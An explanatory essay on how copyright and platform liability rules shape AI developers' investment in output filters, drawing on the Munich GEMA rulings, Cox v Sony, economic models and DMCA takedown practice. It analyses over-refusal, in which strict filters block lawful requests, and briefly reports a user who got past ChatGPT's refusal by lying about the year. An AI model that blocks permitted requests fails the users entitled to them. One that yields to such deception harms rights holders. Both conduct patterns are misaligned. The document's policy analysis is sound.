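# How liability rules affect AI developers' investment in output safeguards

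## Who can be held liable for what a generative model produces?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, music or video in response to a request (a prompt). Most prompts lead to lawful results, but some lead a model to reproduce the words of a copyrighted song, invent a damaging story about a real person, give advice that harms a user, or help someone make a sexual image of a classmate. The developer, meaning the firm that trains the model, can make such outputs rarer, but this takes money and engineering time, and most precautions also block some innocent requests. How much a developer spends depends partly on who pays when an unlawful output gets through.

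Courts and legislators have faced a similar question about online platforms since the 1990s, and their answers have varied by type of harm and by country. Copyright is the most useful place to start because judges have already begun to decide who is liable when a model generates a copy.

### From training data to publication

GEMA, the society that manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos", a German pop hit still in copyright. It then sued OpenAI in Munich. GEMA's prompts were as simple as "What are the lyrics of" followed by the title, according to the judgment on Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's official law database.

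Several firms may have contributed to a model's output before anyone types a prompt. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, an article on US copyright law by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, describes a supply chain of eight stages, from the creation of the original works to the adjustments that developers make after release. If a data supplier copies a vast number of web pages into a training dataset and one of them contains a songwriter's lyrics, the songwriter can sue the supplier for that copy, even if the supplier didn't know the page held a protected song. Some suppliers avoid holding copies. LAION, the non-profit whose datasets helped train the image model Stable Diffusion, publishes links to pictures, which leaves the copying to whoever downloads them.

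The developer copies the dataset to train on it, so it faces a claim over training regardless of what the finished model produces. A further claim arises if the model has memorised a song from the dataset, meaning that its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) allow it to reproduce the lyrics. A Munich court treated memorised lyrics as a copy inside the model.

OpenAI both trains its models and runs ChatGPT. In other cases, a separate firm, the deployer, builds a service on someone else's model, such as an app that runs on Meta's Llama. This deployer had no say in the training data, and Lee and colleagues would treat it as an indirect infringer at most for any infringement in training. The case for holding the deployer liable is stronger when copyrighted lyrics appear in the output, because its service delivered them and it could have filtered them.

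Another possible defendant is the user who typed the request. German law lets private individuals make some copies for their own non-commercial use, but the Munich court held that OpenAI, as a company, could not rely on that exception. A user who posts the lyrics on a public blog goes beyond copying them, because copyright also reserves to the owner the right to show a work to the public. The blog's host then becomes involved as an intermediary, a firm that carries, stores or finds material supplied by others.

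Contracts can partly shift the cost of liability from one party to another. Under an indemnity, one firm promises to pay another's legal costs and damages if a third party sues. Some providers also use their terms of service to try to shift responsibility to the user. In *Infringing AI*, a study of EU and UK law, Rosati concludes from earlier platform cases that such terms may be ineffective against the copyright owner.

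An output safeguard is any measure that stops or changes an unlawful or harmful output, and a firm can install one at several of these points. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. A developer or deployer can screen prompts for particular words, such as song titles, or compare the finished output with a list of protected works and withhold or redo anything too close. Either can also give the model standing instructions, for example to summarise lyrics instead of quoting them. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, expects that complying with the Munich judgment may require several of these safeguards, together with licences or retraining for future models.

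### Who made the copy?

Direct infringement means violating copyright by copying, displaying or distributing a work oneself. In US law it requires neither knowledge nor intent. A court held George Harrison liable for "My Sweet Lord" even though it found that he had copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" subconsciously.

Secondary liability is responsibility for somebody else's infringement. A defendant is vicariously liable if it could control the infringement and profited from it, as when a flea market operator could expel sellers of bootleg records but earned money from the customers they drew. Liability is contributory if the defendant helped or induced the infringer.

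In March 2026 the US Supreme Court greatly narrowed contributory liability for copyright infringement. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider that received at least 163,148 infringement notices in two years and cut off 32 subscribers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury had awarded them $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. As the law firm Sterne Kessler summarises the majority opinion, the provider must intend that people use its service to infringe, and serving known infringers is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept a broader test, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous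 Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). The Court did not review vicarious liability, which an appeals court had already rejected on the facts.

Liability therefore depends heavily on whether the developer or the user made the copy. If the developer did, the songwriter has to prove little beyond the copying, and the developer's excellent but imperfect filter is no defence. If the user did, the songwriter must prove the user's infringement and then show that the developer is liable for it. A general-purpose chatbot probably fits neither of the two descriptions in *Cox*, which leaves vicarious liability. Lee and colleagues think that the operator of a hosted service has the necessary control, since it can filter prompts, retrain the model, reject outputs or shut the service down. The songwriter would still need to show that the operator had a direct financial interest in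 the infringement. Without that proof, the only defendant left is the user, and individual users are seldom worth suing.

US courts identify the direct infringer by asking whose conduct most directly caused the copy. A shop that lets customers work the photocopier is not a direct infringer, but a shop that makes the copies for them is. A chatbot resembles both shops, and Lee and colleagues think the answer may vary with the prompt. If a user asks an image service for "elsa and anna from frozen", the user has chosen the infringement and the service arguably just responds. If the user asks only for "heroic princesses" and receives Elsa and Anna, the service looks like the infringer. A request for a "frozen 3 screenplay", sent to a model trained to write film sequels, might make both the user and the service direct infringers.

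Responsibility is hard to assign when a user asks for song lyrics, because the user names the song but the model supplies every word. In a suit brought by music publishers, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that users cause any lyrics in the output, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The publishers want the judge to rule that the company itself infringed the copyrights in 499 songs, both in training and in outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).

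The Munich Regional Court has twice sided with copyright owners on this question. In the ChatGPT case of November 2025, it held that OpenAI controlled the outputs because it had chosen the training data, carried out the training and designed the model, and the prompts had not dictated the content. Control could pass to a user who "provoked" the output, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025). That judgment is under appeal.

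It is unclear how much a user would have to provoke an output before the developer was no longer liable, but the second case suggests quite a lot. In July 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled against Suno, whose service generates songs. GEMA's side had pasted in the original lyrics of six well-known songs, added the title and a musical style, and repeated the same prompt up to 176 times for a single song. The court still described the prompts as open-ended, because they specified no melody, harmony or rhythm and the recognisable tunes came from the model.

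A user who deceives a safeguard would be a better candidate for liability. Lee and colleagues describe someone who asked ChatGPT to draw the comic-strip characters Calvin and Hobbes, was refused, and then succeeded by lying about the current year so that the strip would seem to be out of copyright. Even there they see a case against the service as well as the user, partly because the refusal showed that the system could detect the problem. A safeguard that sometimes fails can therefore count against the developer as evidence of control.

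A defendant who did copy may still have a defence. In the United States the main one is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the work;
- how much of it the defendant took;
- the effect on the work's market or value.

US courts apply the fair use test to each use separately, so a developer could win on training and lose on outputs. Complete lyrics printed on request have a weak fair use defense because the work is creative, the user gets all of it, and the copy may replace a visit to a licensed lyrics site. Looser borrowing has a stronger defense. The judge in the Anthropic case said at a hearing that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. German law instead has specific exceptions,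 including quotation, pastiche and data mining, and OpenAI failed on every one it tried.

### Five kinds of rule

Copyright's mix of direct and secondary liability is one of several arrangements. The rules that matter for platforms and models fall into five kinds, which differ in what must happen before a firm is liable.

| Kind of rule | When the firm pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Never, for the claims the rule covers | Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, for users' defamatory posts |
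| Safe harbour with conditions | Only if it misses the conditions and is otherwise liable | Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, for users' infringing uploads |
| Fault-based liability | When it was careless, or knew or intended what happened | Contributory infringement in the US |
| Strict liability | Whenever its act breaks the law, however careful it was | Direct infringement in the US |
| Regulatory duty backed by fines | When it neglects the duty, even if no victim sues | The EU AI Act's requirement that providers of general-purpose models have a copyright policy |

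A safe harbour frees an intermediary from liability for users' material if the intermediary meets set conditions. The best-known condition is notice and takedown, which requires a host to remove material promptly after receiving a complaint. The complaint must identify the copyrighted work and the location of the copy. Section 230 has no such condition, but it does not cover copyright claims, so a website that is immune from libel claims over users' posts can still face copyright claims over songs they upload.

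Several kinds of rule can also apply to a single output. In Munich, GEMA did not have to prove fault to obtain an order barring OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics, with a penalty of up to €250,000 per breach. Damages did require fault, and the court found at least negligence, reasoning that OpenAI had known about memorisation since a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked for OpenAI's parent company.

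### Why a model is not simply another host

Safe harbours protect hosts because they store material that other people wrote. The uploader chose the material, the host may never have looked at it, and the host can delete a particular file once someone complains. A generative model composes the output itself. If a user types a dozen words and the model produces a song, no third party has uploaded that song, and it has no address that a complainant could cite. Deleting the user's chat does not stop the model from producing the same verse in another chat.

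OpenAI asked the Munich court for the kind of allowance judges had made for search engines and platforms. The court refused, reasoning that a firm responsible for its model's content is not comparable to a hosting service. Lee and colleagues think that the US safe harbours will not directly cover generative models in most cases either. If they are right, a developer's exposure may be far heavier than YouTube's was for its users' uploads, and what platforms spent under lighter rules does not reliably predict what developers will do.

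The distinction between producing content and passing on someone else's is less clear in some products. A chatbot that searches the web and summarises a page does part of a search engine's job. If a user pastes protected text into the prompt and gets it back, the service has supplied little of its own. Suno's outputs combined words from the user with a tune from the model.

### Two ways for a safeguard to fail

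Under any liability rule, a safeguard can let an unlawful output through or block a lawful one. The second error is called over-removal when a platform removes lawful material and over-refusal when a generative model refuses or blocks a lawful request.

The lyrics cases show how hard it is to block infringing text without also blocking lawful text. A filter that looks only for whole songs would have missed much of what the Munich court found unlawful. One output gave a 25-word chorus correctly and followed it with an invented verse; another reproduced just 15 words of "Männer" before departing from the lyrics. A developer could block any 15-word match, but that would also block a critic's quotation of a verse in a review and, unless someone keeps public-domain songs off the reference list, a carol that has been out of copyright for a century. A cruder filter triggered by song titles would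 turn away people who only want to know what a song is about. Better technology can reduce both kinds of error, but making a given filter stricter means that it misses less infringing text and blocks more lawful text.

Copyright law gives the songwriter a claim if the safeguards fail to block the lyrics. If the safeguards wrongly refuse a user, the developer faces only complaints and lost customers, because copyright law gives that user no claim.

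## How does legal exposure change what a firm spends on safeguards?

Suppose people can sue a firm for unlawful outputs but not for wrongful refusals. Economists normally predict how much the firm will spend on precautions by adding up what it pays at each level of precaution and assuming it picks the cheapest level. They then compare that level with the one that has the lowest total cost for everyone.

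### The firm's costs and society's costs

Call the level of the safeguard s, running from no filter to a very strict one. The firm picks the s that minimises

c(s) + L·e(s) + v·r(s)

Here c(s) is the cost of building and running the safeguard, e(s) is the number of unlawful outputs it misses, and r(s) is the number of lawful requests it refuses. The firm expects to pay L in liability for each missed output, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices or sues. It loses v on each refusal, perhaps because the customer cancels. A stricter safeguard raises c and r and lowers e.

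Other people bear costs that don't appear in this sum. An escaped copy does harm h to the songwriter, whether or not the songwriter ever collects damages. A wrongful refusal costs the user something as well as the firm, and w stands for their combined loss. The best safeguard for society therefore minimises

c(s) + h·e(s) + w·r(s)

Damages drop out of society's sum because they only move money from the firm to the songwriter.

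An example with invented figures shows how the two sums can point to different filters. Suppose a chatbot firm has three options, with these results per million requests:

| Safeguard | Cost in dollars | Unlawful outputs that escape | Lawful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 30 | 200 |
| Strict | 4,000 | 10 | 5,000 |

Each escape does $100 of harm (h). Each wrongful refusal costs the firm $0.50 (v) and costs the firm and the user together $2 (w). With the moderate filter, society loses 1,000 for the filter, 3,000 in harm and 400 in refusals, or 4,400 in all. The totals for each option are:

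| Safeguard | Firm's total if L = 0 | Firm's total if L = 100 | Firm's total if L = 500 | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Moderate | 1,100 | 4,100 | 16,100 | 4,400 |
| Strict | 6,500 | 7,500 | 11,500 | 15,000 |

The firm installs no filter if it has no liability, the moderate filter if its liability equals the harm, and the strict filter if it owes $500 for each unlawful output that gets through. The moderate filter is best for society. The strict filter is worse than no filter at all, because it stops only 20 more unlawful outputs than the moderate one and refuses 4,800 more lawful requests.

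The firm would choose the moderate filter at any L between about $16 and $270, so courts could misjudge the harm quite badly without changing the firm's choice. The range is this wide partly because the example has only three filter settings. If the firm could adjust the filter gradually, it would make the filter a little stricter with each rise in L.

A firm blocks too much when it faces large damages and loses little by turning people away. High liability alone doesn't lead it to choose the strict filter. If the firm bore the full $2 cost of every refusal, then at L = 500 the moderate filter would cost it $16,400 and the strict one $19,000, so it would keep the moderate one. Competition from a chatbot that refuses less would raise v, the firm's loss per refusal, and weaken the incentive to block too much.

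The gap between v and w affects how much a firm spends on making its filter accurate, as well as how strict it makes the filter. Suppose the moderate filter could be improved to refuse 50 lawful requests instead of 200, without missing more unlawful outputs. Society would gain $300 per million requests, but the firm would gain only $75, so it would reject the improvement if it cost $100.

### Takedown and negligence

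Under notice and takedown, the firm owes nothing for an escape that nobody reports. For a reported one, it pays only to handle the complaint and remove the material. If owners report half of the escapes and each complaint costs the firm $10, an escape costs the firm $5 on average. The moderate filter starts to pay for itself only at about $16 per escape, so the firm installs no filter.

If promptly removing a reported copy prevents all the harm from it, society loses 5,500 under this arrangement, with 500 in handling costs and 5,000 in harm from the 50 copies nobody found. It would lose 10,000 with no filter and no takedowns. Combining takedowns with a moderate filter would reduce the loss to 3,050, but the firm has no reason to buy the filter.

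Under a negligence rule, the firm pays damages only if its safeguards fell short of what the law required. Suppose a court has clearly said that the moderate filter is sufficient. Even at L = 500, the firm then owes no damages with the moderate filter and pays 1,100, compared with 6,500 with the strict filter and 50,000 with none. A clear standard can therefore keep excessive damages from causing excessive blocking, but only if the court knows which filter is best. If it required the strict filter by mistake and damages were high, firms would install it.

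An unclear standard can lead a firm to spend either more or less on safeguards. Suppose the firm believes there is a 40 percent chance that a court will find the moderate filter inadequate, but is sure the strict one would pass. At L = 500, the moderate filter has an expected cost of 7,100, so the firm pays 6,500 for the strict one. At L = 100, the same doubt doesn't change the firm's choice, because the moderate filter would be cheaper even if the firm were certain to lose in court. If courts are lenient, uncertainty can instead lead a firm to use no filter. At L = 100, a firm that expects to lose only one case in ten without a filter expects to pay 1,000 in liability, slightly less than the cost of the moderate filter.

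Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence should be the main rule for physical and similar injuries from AI models, partly because developers provide benefits to the public that they can't charge for. A court can consider those benefits when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, while strict liability makes the developer pay for harms without crediting the benefits. In the example, this is the problem of v being smaller than w. Direct copyright infringement doesn't depend on carelessness, so for copyright his argument can only support changing the law.

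Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. The simple model leaves this problem out because it assumes that the firm already knows e(s). In practice the firm has to run tests to find out, and the results may become evidence against it. The Munich finding of negligence rested on what OpenAI already knew about memorisation, so a developer could conclude that it is safer not to test. The study in that case was public, however, so ignorance would have been hard to claim.

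### A model of copyright filters

*Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) models notice and takedown on an advertising-funded platform that hosts other people's uploads. An upload is lawful with probability β, and parodies and other fair uses count as lawful. The platform chooses how strict its filter is, from s = 0 to s = 1, and each step up costs more than the last. The filter stops an infringing upload with probability s and a lawful one with probability γs, where γ measures how error-prone the technology is.

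Copyright owners later find a fraction η of the infringing uploads that got through and send notices, which cost the platform k each to process. Each copy they miss causes harm h. The uploaders have too little money to be worth suing.

With no liability, the platform in this model installs no filter, because blocking anything only loses advertising revenue. Notice and takedown gives it one reason to filter, because each infringing upload it stops may save it a notice. But it still earns advertising revenue on infringing uploads that nobody finds, and it ignores the harm they do. It also ignores the enjoyment that users and uploaders lose when the filter blocks something, which pushes it to filter more. If the harm from undetected copies outweighs that lost enjoyment, the filter is too weak, and the shortfall grows as the harm rises or detection gets worse.

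The remedy that De Chiara and colleagues propose is a payment to the state each time an infringement comes to light, even if the platform removes it at once. This would end the safe harbour in its usual form. The ideal payment, d, is

d = (1 − η)h/η − u·[γβ + (1 − β)(1 − η)] / [(1 − β)η]

where u is the combined benefit to users and uploaders of having an item online. The first part charges the platform for the copies nobody found. If owners find one copy in four, three go unfound for each one found, so the platform pays three times the harm. The second part is a discount for the material that a stricter filter would take away from people. With half of the copies found, h = 1,000, u = 100 and γ = 0.2 (again invented), the payment is 860 if half of all uploads are lawful and 540 if nine in ten are.

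The payment could turn negative if people valued the blocked material highly enough, which would mean the platform was already filtering too much. Debatably, u includes the pleasure people take in infringing uploads. The economists also worked out a narrower version that includes only the platform's profit and the owner's harm, and in that version the discount disappears.

In a numerical example with assumed parameters, the new payment raised total welfare by 38 percent compared with notice and takedown. Copyright owners gained, while the platform, its users and the uploaders all lost. The 38 percent is illustrative, not an estimate for any real platform. The regulator would also need to know how much harm undetected copies cause, which is almost by definition hard to measure.

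The second half of the analysis covers mistaken notices, which a copyright owner can reduce by spending more on checking. The owner has no reason to do so if the platform removes everything on request. The platform will contest a notice only if the advertising revenue and compensation it expects justify the legal fees and the risk of damages. Raising the damages against platforms therefore makes them less willing to defend lawful uploads, and owners respond by checking less.

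De Chiara and colleagues would balance the platform's liability by making owners pay when a court rejects their notices. In one of their numerical examples, an infringement causes harm of 1,000. If the platform must pay that full amount when it wrongly resists a notice, the owner should pay 670.5 for a notice that fails in court. If owners pay nothing for failed notices, the platform's damages should be only 11.8. On this reasoning, a law that imposes heavy damages for infringement and almost none for false notices produces too many false notices.

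In an extension, the platform can also pay to reduce the error rate, γ. It gains more from this spending when the filter is stricter, because there are more mistakes to avoid. A legislator who can set only the one payment should therefore aim for a somewhat stricter filter than would otherwise be ideal, so that the platform invests more in accuracy.

Chatbots probably make infringement even harder to detect. A copyright owner can search a public video site for copies, but a chatbot delivers its output to one person in a private conversation. In the Munich cases, GEMA's side had to generate the copies itself. If owners found only one infringing output in a hundred, the first part of the formula would equal 99 times the harm.

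Low detection weakens ordinary damages too. In the chatbot example, if owners collect damages of $100 on only one escape in ten, the firm's expected liability is $10 per escape, and it goes back to using no filter. Damages of $1,000 would restore the right incentive. The multiplier is ten rather than nine because the copies that owners find have already done their harm. Statutory damages, which US plaintiffs can claim per work without proving any loss, may provide such a multiplier, but they aren't tied to the detection rate, so they can also be too high.

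### Firms that can't pay and firms that are small

Large damages have little effect on a firm that can't pay them. Suppose the chatbot firm has only $3,000 in assets and L is 100. Without a filter, it would owe $10,000, so a lawsuit would take everything it has. The moderate filter and its refusals would cost $1,100, leaving $1,900 to pay $3,000 in damages, so a lawsuit would still take everything. If there is any chance that nobody sues, the firm is better off without the filter.

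When a firm can't pay for all the harm it causes, one answer is to make a richer firm liable for the rest. Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, studied platforms that connect users with firms, some of them harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for all the damage they do, making the platform liable adds nothing useful. If they can't, liability for the unpaid part gives the platform a reason to audit firms, block harmful ones and charge more for access. A large developer could play a similar role for start-ups that run services on its model, provided it can tell which ones are careless.

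*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo 2023, revised 2025) finds a more mixed result for online marketplaces. If the platform in the model can choose, it accepts no liability, because sharing liability would make sellers less careful. Compulsory liability can help or hurt consumers. It does more good when the platform faces competition or has weak market power, and it encourages the platform to screen out sellers who couldn't pay damages.

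Small firms have a separate problem if much of a filter's cost is fixed. Suppose the moderate filter costs $1,000 regardless of how many requests it handles. A firm with 100,000 requests would pay one cent per request, while a firm with ten million would pay a hundredth of a cent. At L = 100, the small firm would be better off without the filter, because it would pay $1,000 in damages instead of a total of $1,310 with the filter.

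Going without the filter is also the right choice for the small firm when costs to society are counted. This becomes a problem if a court or regulator requires every firm to use the same filter. Even without such a requirement, the small firm pays a full cent per request in damages, while the large firm pays about a third of a cent for its filter, refusals and damages combined. Limiting the rule to large firms may not fix this, since Zennyo found that regulations aimed only at incumbents may deter new platforms from entering.

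A small firm could instead rent a filter, as some hosting platforms do from Audible Magic, a company that identifies copyrighted recordings. De Chiara and colleagues considered a platform that can't verify how strict its supplier has made the filter. The platform has to pay the supplier for each item flagged, so a stricter filter costs more and the platform settles for a weaker one. Paying per flag also gives the supplier a reason to flag lawful material. The economists suggest that it would be better to pay the supplier a share of the platform's profits.

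### Developers and the people who use their models

The discussion so far has assumed that one firm controls the safeguard and pays when it fails. But when a deployer runs a service on another firm's model, or a professional relies on a chatbot's answer, the party best able to improve the model may not be the one that pays.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a developer that sells an AI system to an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the expert can't see how much it has spent. The expert can check the system's answer, at some cost, and will catch some errors. If the expert acts on a wrong answer, a client may suffer.

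If only the expert using the system is liable, the developer spends nothing on extra accuracy. Customers would pay more for a better system, but they can't tell it from a worse one, so the developer can't recover the cost. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest but usually makes the expert less careful, since someone else will pay for a mistake. An expert who cares about reputation may instead check the system's output too much or avoid using the system.

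Which effect matters more depends on how good the technology is. Holding the expert liable is best only where human checking is essential. Once the system is accurate enough that checking adds little, the developer should be liable. Better technology can also make things worse for a while if it leads experts to stop checking when they still should.

The three economists say that readers can apply the model to copyright by imagining a composer who doesn't know whether AI-written music copies an existing song. Recognizing an obscure melody is probably harder for a composer than looking up a citation is for a lawyer. If so, making the user check has less benefit for copyright, which strengthens the case for making the developer liable. The model also suggests a commercial reason for Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers against copyright suits over its AI software. A developer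 that accepts L itself gives customers reason to believe it will invest in avoiding infringement.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, looked at a developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The agencies bear the cost of any accidents. Competition leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer tends to invest too little, because the access fees it negotiates give it only part of the value that a safer model creates.

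In Tsoy's model, a developer that is liable for accidents has a direct reason to invest more in safety. But liability also makes the business less profitable, which reduces investment, and the developer may pass on some of the cost through higher fees. A legal minimum level of safety does raise investment, although a demanding one cuts profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful. This fits training that reduces both harmful outputs and needless refusals, but it leaves out the refusals that a stricter filter adds, so the analysis can't show when liability would cause over-refusal.

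All these models assume that a firm should be liable for close to the full harm. That may be too much liability when someone can respond strategically to a safeguard. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both use AI to search for flaws in the bank's software. Greater liability makes the bank repair more flaws, but an attacker who expects the repairs will hurry to attack first. The extra defence can then cost more than the harm it prevents, and partial liability can be the better rule. A copyright filter probably creates less of a rush, because song lyrics don't become harder to copy over time.

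### Liability for training

A developer may also owe money for copying works into its training data. Call this amount T. The firm's total becomes

c(s) + L·e(s) + v·r(s) + T

Liability for training, T, is the same at every level of s, so however large it is, it doesn't affect which filter is cheapest and gives a developer no direct reason to filter outputs. In the example, a firm with L = 0 still prefers no filter after a $1 million training bill is added to all three options. The same holds for liability based on the Munich court's view that memorised lyrics are themselves a copy inside the model, because a filter can stop users from seeing the lyrics but doesn't change the parameters.

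Liability for training can change a company's choice of data. In *Generative AI and Copyright*, Yang and Zhang (2024) modelled an AI company that may have to pay creators for training on their work. When plenty of older material is available, free use of it improves the AI model and benefits everyone. When the company depends on new work, free use can backfire, because creators produce less and the company runs short of training data. The simulated company decides how much material to buy and how good an AI model to build, but it has no output filter to adjust.

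The same limitation applies to the best-known economic comparison of copyright rules for generative AI, *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024). The paper considers one AI developer and a very large number of creators, and assumes there are too many works for the developer to negotiate licences before training. Customers of the finished model can sometimes get a creator's work from it instead of buying the original, which Gans calls leakage. Nobody knows in advance which creators will suffer much leakage.

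Gans compared three rules:

- Under no copyright, the developer trains on everything and pays nothing.
- Under full copyright, damages are so high that it uses none of the material.
- Under a rule he likens to fair use, the developer trains on everything and later compensates creators whose leakage turns out to exceed a threshold.

No copyright leads to better AI and weaker incentives for creators, and full copyright does the reverse. With the particular cost and demand functions Gans chose, no copyright is better for society if

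g > m²/(2(1 − m))

where m is the average leakage and g measures how much creators' work lowers the cost of building a good model. If customers can get a work through the AI a fifth of the time, g has to exceed only 0.025. If they can get it half of the time, g has to exceed 0.25. The case for free training therefore weakens quickly as leakage grows.

In this model, compensating creators after the event works better than no copyright and can work better than full copyright. The developer keeps all the training material, and creators know they will recover serious losses. Lowering the threshold for compensation improves the result further, until the developer could no longer afford the damages. The analysis leaves out the cost of proving and calculating each loss, which Gans acknowledges could matter in practice.

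Gans's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption about licences. The April 2024 draft of his paper also covered smaller models, trained on material whose owners the developer can identify and approach. For these models, copyright protection worked better than no protection, because the two sides could agree a price and creators invested more in their work. Developers have since signed licences with some large publishers, so the real market is somewhere between his two cases.

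In Gans's model, leakage depends on what the developer trains on, not on any filter. If a filter could reduce leakage, damages for leakage would give the developer a reason to use one, as L does in the simple sum. A threshold would complicate this incentive, because the developer would gain most by bringing a creator's losses just below the threshold and nothing by reducing them further. Gans also leaves open whether the developer or the user should pay.

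Liability for outputs can lead a developer to change its training data. Memorisation is more common when a text appears many times in the training set, according to an OpenAI statement that Gans quotes. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proposes that the developer pay for an infringing output if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Under that rule, a developer could reduce what it owes by removing duplicates before training, and might never install an output filter.

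A filter could still help indirectly in a dispute over training. It might make a lawsuit less likely, since owners often learn that a model has memorised their work by getting it to repeat a passage. It might also strengthen a fair use defence by limiting harm to the original's market. If a court excuses the training partly because the filter keeps copies from reaching users, then T does depend on s, and the simple sum leaves out one of the developer's reasons to filter.

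## What did the US safe harbours lead platforms to build?

In the economic models, a host that only has to act on complaints will process them and do little filtering of its own. The United States has had this kind of rule for copyright since 1998, in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Most hosts have behaved roughly as the models predict. A few, most famously YouTube, built or rented expensive filters that the law doesn't require.

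### The terms of section 512

The official text of the statute, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protects four activities:

- carrying material across a network, as an internet provider does;
- caching, which means keeping temporary copies so that pages load faster;
- storing material for users, as a video site does;
- linking to material, as a search engine does.

A firm that qualifies owes no damages or legal fees for infringement that arises from the covered activity, although a court can still order it to block a particular item or account. A firm that doesn't meet the conditions isn't automatically liable, because the copyright owner must still prove direct or secondary infringement. Since *Cox* narrowed contributory liability in 2026, some intermediaries may need the safe harbour less.

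To qualify for the safe harbour, a host must register an agent to receive complaints and remove material promptly when a valid complaint arrives. Even without a complaint, it must act if it knows material is infringing or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent ("red-flag knowledge"). It loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It also needs a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", a phrase the statute doesn't define.

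A host doesn't have to monitor for infringement to keep its safe harbour, but it must accommodate any "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. Owners and service providers must have developed these measures together in an open process, and the measures can't impose substantial costs on the services. A private filter that costs millions of dollars wouldn't qualify.

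### What happens to a single notice

Suppose a film student uploads a video essay that includes 40 seconds of a copyrighted song, and the song's publisher objects. The publisher sends the site's agent a signed notice with its contact details, the name of the song and the location of the video. The publisher must also state that the information is accurate and that it believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. It risks perjury only over its claim to represent the copyright owner.

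If the notice doesn't say where the video is, it can't be used as evidence that the site knew about the infringement. If the notice lacks only a formality, such as the signature, the site has to try to help the publisher correct it.

The site takes the video down and tells the student, who can send a counter-notice if they think the use is fair. The student must provide a name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The site forwards the counter-notice to the publisher and must restore the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the publisher has sued the student. Even if the publisher drops the matter, a lawful video can stay offline for two weeks or more.

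Removing the video carries very little legal risk for the site, because the student can't successfully sue over a good-faith removal if the site follows these steps. If the site leaves an infringing video up, it may owe statutory damages of up to $150,000 for the song.

A publisher that sends a false notice doesn't risk much either. If it knowingly makes a false claim of infringement, it must pay the resulting damages and legal fees, but the victim has to prove that it knew the claim was false. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice, but that a sincere belief that the use is unlawful protects them from liability, even if the belief is wrong. Section 512 therefore comes close to the combination that De Chiara and colleagues warned about, with heavy damages for infringement and almost none for false notices.

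### How services handle notices

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on confidential surveys and interviews with 29 online services, as well as with large copyright owners and the firms that send notices for them. The researchers started with the 100 most visited websites in the United States and then followed up referrals, so the sample isn't statistically representative. No notorious piracy sites took part.

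Twenty of the 29 services handled notices by hand. Services of this kind typically received dozens or hundreds of notices a year, and nine of the 29 received fewer than 100 in 2013. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported receiving 21 requests in 2014 and rejected 76 percent of them, while Reddit rejected 62 percent of 176.

Most services said they removed material when in doubt. Four removed everything they were asked to. Another, which had a review board for difficult notices, described leaving disputed material up as "betting the company". Staff at one service searched up to six times for material that a notice described badly, because they feared statutory damages. About 7 or 8 percent of the requests it received were for material that wasn't on its servers.

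Counter-notices did little to correct mistakes. Only one respondent received more than a handful a year, and many received none, including some that handled thousands of notices. One sender of notices had received seven counter-notices, according to WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), a summary of the research published by Stanford. Five pointed out errors, and the other two came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that were probably beyond the reach of US courts.

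The other nine services used automation, filters or both. Copyright owners had begun hiring firms whose software searched the web for titles and sent notices in bulk. Google received 4,275 notices in 2009 and 441,370 in 2012, and the 2012 notices contained more than 54 million requests. Services that received notices on this scale wrote software to sort them and carry out the removals. Some also processed notices from trusted senders faster. One service automatically removed the material a trusted sender had reported, before anyone had looked at it.

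These services were still doing what section 512 requires, only faster, but others went further. Some let copyright owners delete files themselves, and one enforcement firm could do this at 18 file-hosting services. Dropbox computes a code, called a hash, from each file named in a notice and uses it to stop other users from sharing identical files. Fingerprinting software compares how recordings sound or look, so it can catch a song that someone has shifted slightly in pitch or saved in another format, which a hash would miss. The dominant fingerprinting systems were Audible Magic, which sites can rent, and Content ID, which YouTube built for itself.

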